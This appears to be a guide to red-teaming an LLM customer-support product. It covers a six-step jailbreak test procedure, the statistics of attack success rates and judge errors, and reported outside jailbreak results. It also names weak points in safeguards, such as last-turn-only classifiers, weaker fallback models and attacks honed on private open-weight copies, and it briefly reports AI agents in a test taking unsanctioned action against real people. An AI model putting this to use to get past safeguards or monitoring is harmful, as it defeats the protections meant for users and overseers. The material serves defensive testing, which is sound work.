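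Security researchers are especially likely to be wrongly suspected, because testing a system's defences involves many of the same requests as attacking it. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research and defensive work. It offers a programme of reviewed access, in which each approval covers a specific person or service, project and model. An integrator whose customers include security researchers can agree the scope of their work in advance, so that a reviewer can check flagged requests against it. Exempting the researchers' accounts from monitoring would make those accounts valuable to steal.

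None of this applies to an open-weight model that someone runs privately, because no provider receives the requests. A team that offers such a model to others has to do all the logging and review itself. An attacker can also develop an attack on a private copy. If the attack also works on a hosted model, the hosted service may receive only one attempt, with no earlier failures for its monitoring to detect.

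## Testing whether the defences hold

Monitoring can miss an attack that succeeds on the first attempt, so the shop also has to test the product for weaknesses before customers use it and again whenever it changes.

### Testing the product that customers use

Published results for a model describe a different system from the one an integrator deploys. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the responses. An integrator that uses the API writes its own system prompt, so it can't predict its product's behaviour from either result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak results without the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production.

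The tester should use a copy of the product with the same server code, prompt, gateway, classifiers and fallback model. The copy needs invented orders and a refund tool that makes no real payments, so that tests don't affect real customers. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A support chat can do far less than those agents, but it can still email a real customer during a test.

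The test has six steps:

1. Record the version of every component. Fix the number of attempts, the judge and the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Send requests straight to the server instead of through the web page, and try to set every field that customers shouldn't control. These include the system prompt, role labels, earlier assistant turns, prefills, tool results, sampling values, schemas, token limits and another customer's conversation identifier.
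3. Send prohibited requests through the chat as a customer would. Vary the length of the history, the number of turns and any setting that customers can choose.
4. Give the assistant harmless tasks at the same lengths, such as finding the order number for the cracked kettle after 25 exchanges about other products.
5. Give a skilled person a fixed number of hours to defeat the product, and record how long each success takes.
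6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, gateway, classifier or settings.

The second step needs few repetitions because the server's code should treat the same request the same way each time, and a single accepted field is a bug. The third step needs many trials because the model's replies vary. In a product that accepts documents, three history lengths, three numbers of turns and two answer styles make 18 combinations. If the tester divides 300 trials among them, each combination gets about 17. The 300 trials are enough to estimate an overall rate, but 17 are too few to estimate the rate for any one combination precisely.

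To test long histories, the tester should have a simulated customer talk to the assistant instead of inventing the assistant's turns, because models sometimes notice inserted text and this could change the result. The tester should also run the harmless tasks with the shop's own defences switched off and compare the number of correct answers, to measure how much the defences reduce the assistant's usefulness.

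A provider's monitoring can also distort the test. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk, so a test account that has sent hundreds of harmful requests may get safer replies than an attacker's new account would. The shop should agree the test with its provider beforehand and repeat the same few borderline but harmless questions throughout. If refusals of those questions rise during the test, the provider may have started treating the account differently.

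### How one system can score 1% or 60%

The attack success rate depends on four choices by the tester. In this invented example, the system stays the same and each row changes one choice from the row above:

| 100 requests about | Attempts per request | Attacker | Judge counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | Fixed prompts | Complete, usable answers | 1% |
| Weapons | 10 | Fixed prompts | Complete, usable answers | 6% |
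| Weapons | 10 | Adapts to each reply | Complete, usable answers | 24% |
| Weapons | 10 | Adapts to each reply | Anything except a refusal | 41% |
| Fraud and harassment | 10 | Adapts to each reply | Anything except a refusal | 60% |

A vendor and a critic could honestly report the first and last figures respectively, so anyone reading a success rate needs to know all four choices.

The subject of the test requests matters because providers defend some subjects much better than others. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found the same safeguards much easier to defeat in other areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's red team, gives a figure of about 10 minutes for defeating safeguards on requests outside the well-defended subset. For the kitchen shop, most test requests should concern its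 own risks, such as undeserved refunds, other customers' addresses and dangerous advice about cleaning products.

The requests also have to be hard enough to distinguish a good defence from a slightly better one. Anthropic built new safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6 because models passed almost everything in its older ones.

Testers should report both the success rate per attempt and the share of requests that succeed at least once. They should also combine fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed prompts make it easy to compare two versions of a product, but they don't change in response to the assistant's replies.

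### What no successes in 300 trials means

If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no successful attacks in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the attack's success rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. If one of the 300 trials succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

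An attack success rate just under 1% may be too high for a product that allows unlimited retries. The upper limit on that rate also applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers don't pick at random from the tester's list, so even if every fixed prompt fails, the test sets no upper limit on how often someone who studies the product will succeed.

### Trials that share a template

Testers often write a few templates and insert many different requests into each. Suppose 300 trials come from 10 templates with 30 requests each. If the model has learned to recognise one template, the attack may fail in all 30 of its trials for the same reason, and the later ones add little information.

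A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per template and ρ is the correlation between two trials that share one. At 0, sharing a template makes no difference, and at 1 it decides the result completely.

| ρ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 122 | 2.4% |
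| 0.2 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If a test has no successes, every trial has the same result, so the tester can't tell which row applies. The tester has to estimate ρ from an earlier test that had some successes, or assume a cautious value. Adding templates lowers the limit more than adding requests per template. With a ρ of 0.2, using 100 templates with three requests each lowers the limit from 6.6% to about 1.4%.

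Sending the same request several times creates a similar problem. AISI has released HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations whose results fall into such groups.

### Judge errors at low rates

Like a safety classifier's flags, most of a judge's reports can be false when harmful answers are rare. If s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, it will report a rate of

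r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 5 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about 4 or 5 harmful replies and 20 harmless ones, so the tester will report a rate of 2.4% when the true rate is 0.5%. If the judge flagged no harmless replies but missed half of the harmful ones, the tester would report 0.25%.

In principle, the tester can correct the result with

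p = (r − f) / (s − f)

This correction works badly at low rates, because a small error in f changes the result a lot. In the example, the tester gets the right answer of 0.5% by using the true value of f, 2%. If the tester believes that f is 1.5%, the corrected rate is about 1.1%, and if the tester believes that it is 2.5%, the corrected rate is below zero.

Having a person read every flagged reply is better, and in this example there are only about 24. Missed replies are harder to find. If the reviewer reads 300 unflagged replies chosen at random and all are harmless, up to 1% of the unflagged replies could still be harmful, twice the true rate. Replies that scored just below the judge's threshold, or that a second judge flagged, are more likely to be misses, so the tester should read those as well as the random sample.

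### Comparing results after a change

A small test can easily miss a weakened defence. A tester needs about 770 independent trials before a change and 770 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same requests on both versions helps, because the tester can read the cases whose outcome changed.

The field checks take minutes, so the shop can run them on every release, and it can run the full test after any of the changes listed in step 6. It should also keep every attack that once worked and try it again, though this shows only whether earlier repairs still work. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions on the older jailbreaks it tried, but it still found additional techniques when it searched for new ones.

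### What outside testing shows about current systems

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later, both from 2024 or 2025. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

That increase comes from only two systems and the best-defended subject. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, the time needed to jailbreak the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider. More capable models were not clearly safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

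AISI also defeated the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that breaking OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, probably in the same test. That time can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology because the subjects differ.

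Expert hours may also become a worse measure of how hard a system is to attack. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so some attackers may be able to replace expert time with computing power.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals for Astra:

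| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 87.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes Astra's own rates more convincing. Astra also improved against attackers who adapted over several turns. An integrator that chooses Luna to save money gets noticeably weaker refusals, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much.

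SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, tested Astra, with its safeguards active, on a different set of biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused or failed to answer 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The 82.9% is lower than OpenAI's figures for the model without safeguards, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of requests and scoring rules.

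Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra, with more information about its safeguards than ordinary users have. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. One part of OpenAI's own automated testing, which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether less severe ones exist. Anthropic had published only an early draft of its severity scale when it redeployed Fable 5. The classifiers for Fable 5.1 cause fewer false alarms than those for Fable 5 did at launch, but still block some harmless cyber work.

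Independent evidence on safeguards may become scarcer. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had bypassed the institute (AISI) for the first time. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that the safeguards were off, so the result doesn't measure their strength.

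### Failures that tests often miss

A product can pass hundreds of trials because the tester never reaches the weak part. Each of these failures has a sign that the tester can look for:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| A gateway silently ignores a setting | A forbidden value returns a normal reply, or a five-token limit produces a long one |
| A classifier reads only the last turn | Its score for the same last message never changes, whatever comes before it |
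| The fallback model has weaker safeguards | Harmful replies cluster under the fallback model's name in the logs |
| A second endpoint skips validation | It accepts an unknown field that the main endpoint rejects, or the provider counts more requests than the shop logged |

To check the classifier safely, the tester can configure the copy to flag a harmless nonsense phrase, then place that phrase in an early turn. To check the fallback model, the tester should make the copy use that model for every request and repeat the whole test. The logged model names also help when someone reports a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model.

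A provider's monitoring can also differ between endpoints. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for harmful actions the user didn't request, but not in its older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer Responses API, the system can raise an alert but can't link the requests to each other or pause the conversation. A shop that changes endpoint should therefore repeat the test, even if it keeps the same model.

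The test may also be faulty. OpenAI misconfigured its evaluation of Astra on a set of health tests and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them. A tester can guard against such faults by switching off one defence at a time in the copy and confirming that the test detects the difference. OpenAI gave AISI similar control over its biological safeguards so that AISI could examine individual parts of the system.

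### Acceptance checklist

The shop can release the product when all of these statements are true:

- The tested copy matches the live product, and the record lists the version of every component.
- Every endpoint rejects and logs every field that customers may not set.
- The refund tool rejects amounts above the limit, whatever the model writes.
- The results state the requests, attempts, attacker and judge, and include both the rate per attempt and the share of requests that succeeded at least once.
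- The upper 95% limit, adjusted for shared templates, is below the rate that the shop chose in advance.
- A person has read every flagged reply and a sample of the others.
- The assistant completes harmless tasks at the longest permitted length, and the loss caused by the defences is within the limit that the shop set.
- The fallback model passes the same tests.
- The test detects a failure when the tester deliberately switches off a defence.
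- A named person will repeat the test after each change and can restore the previous version.
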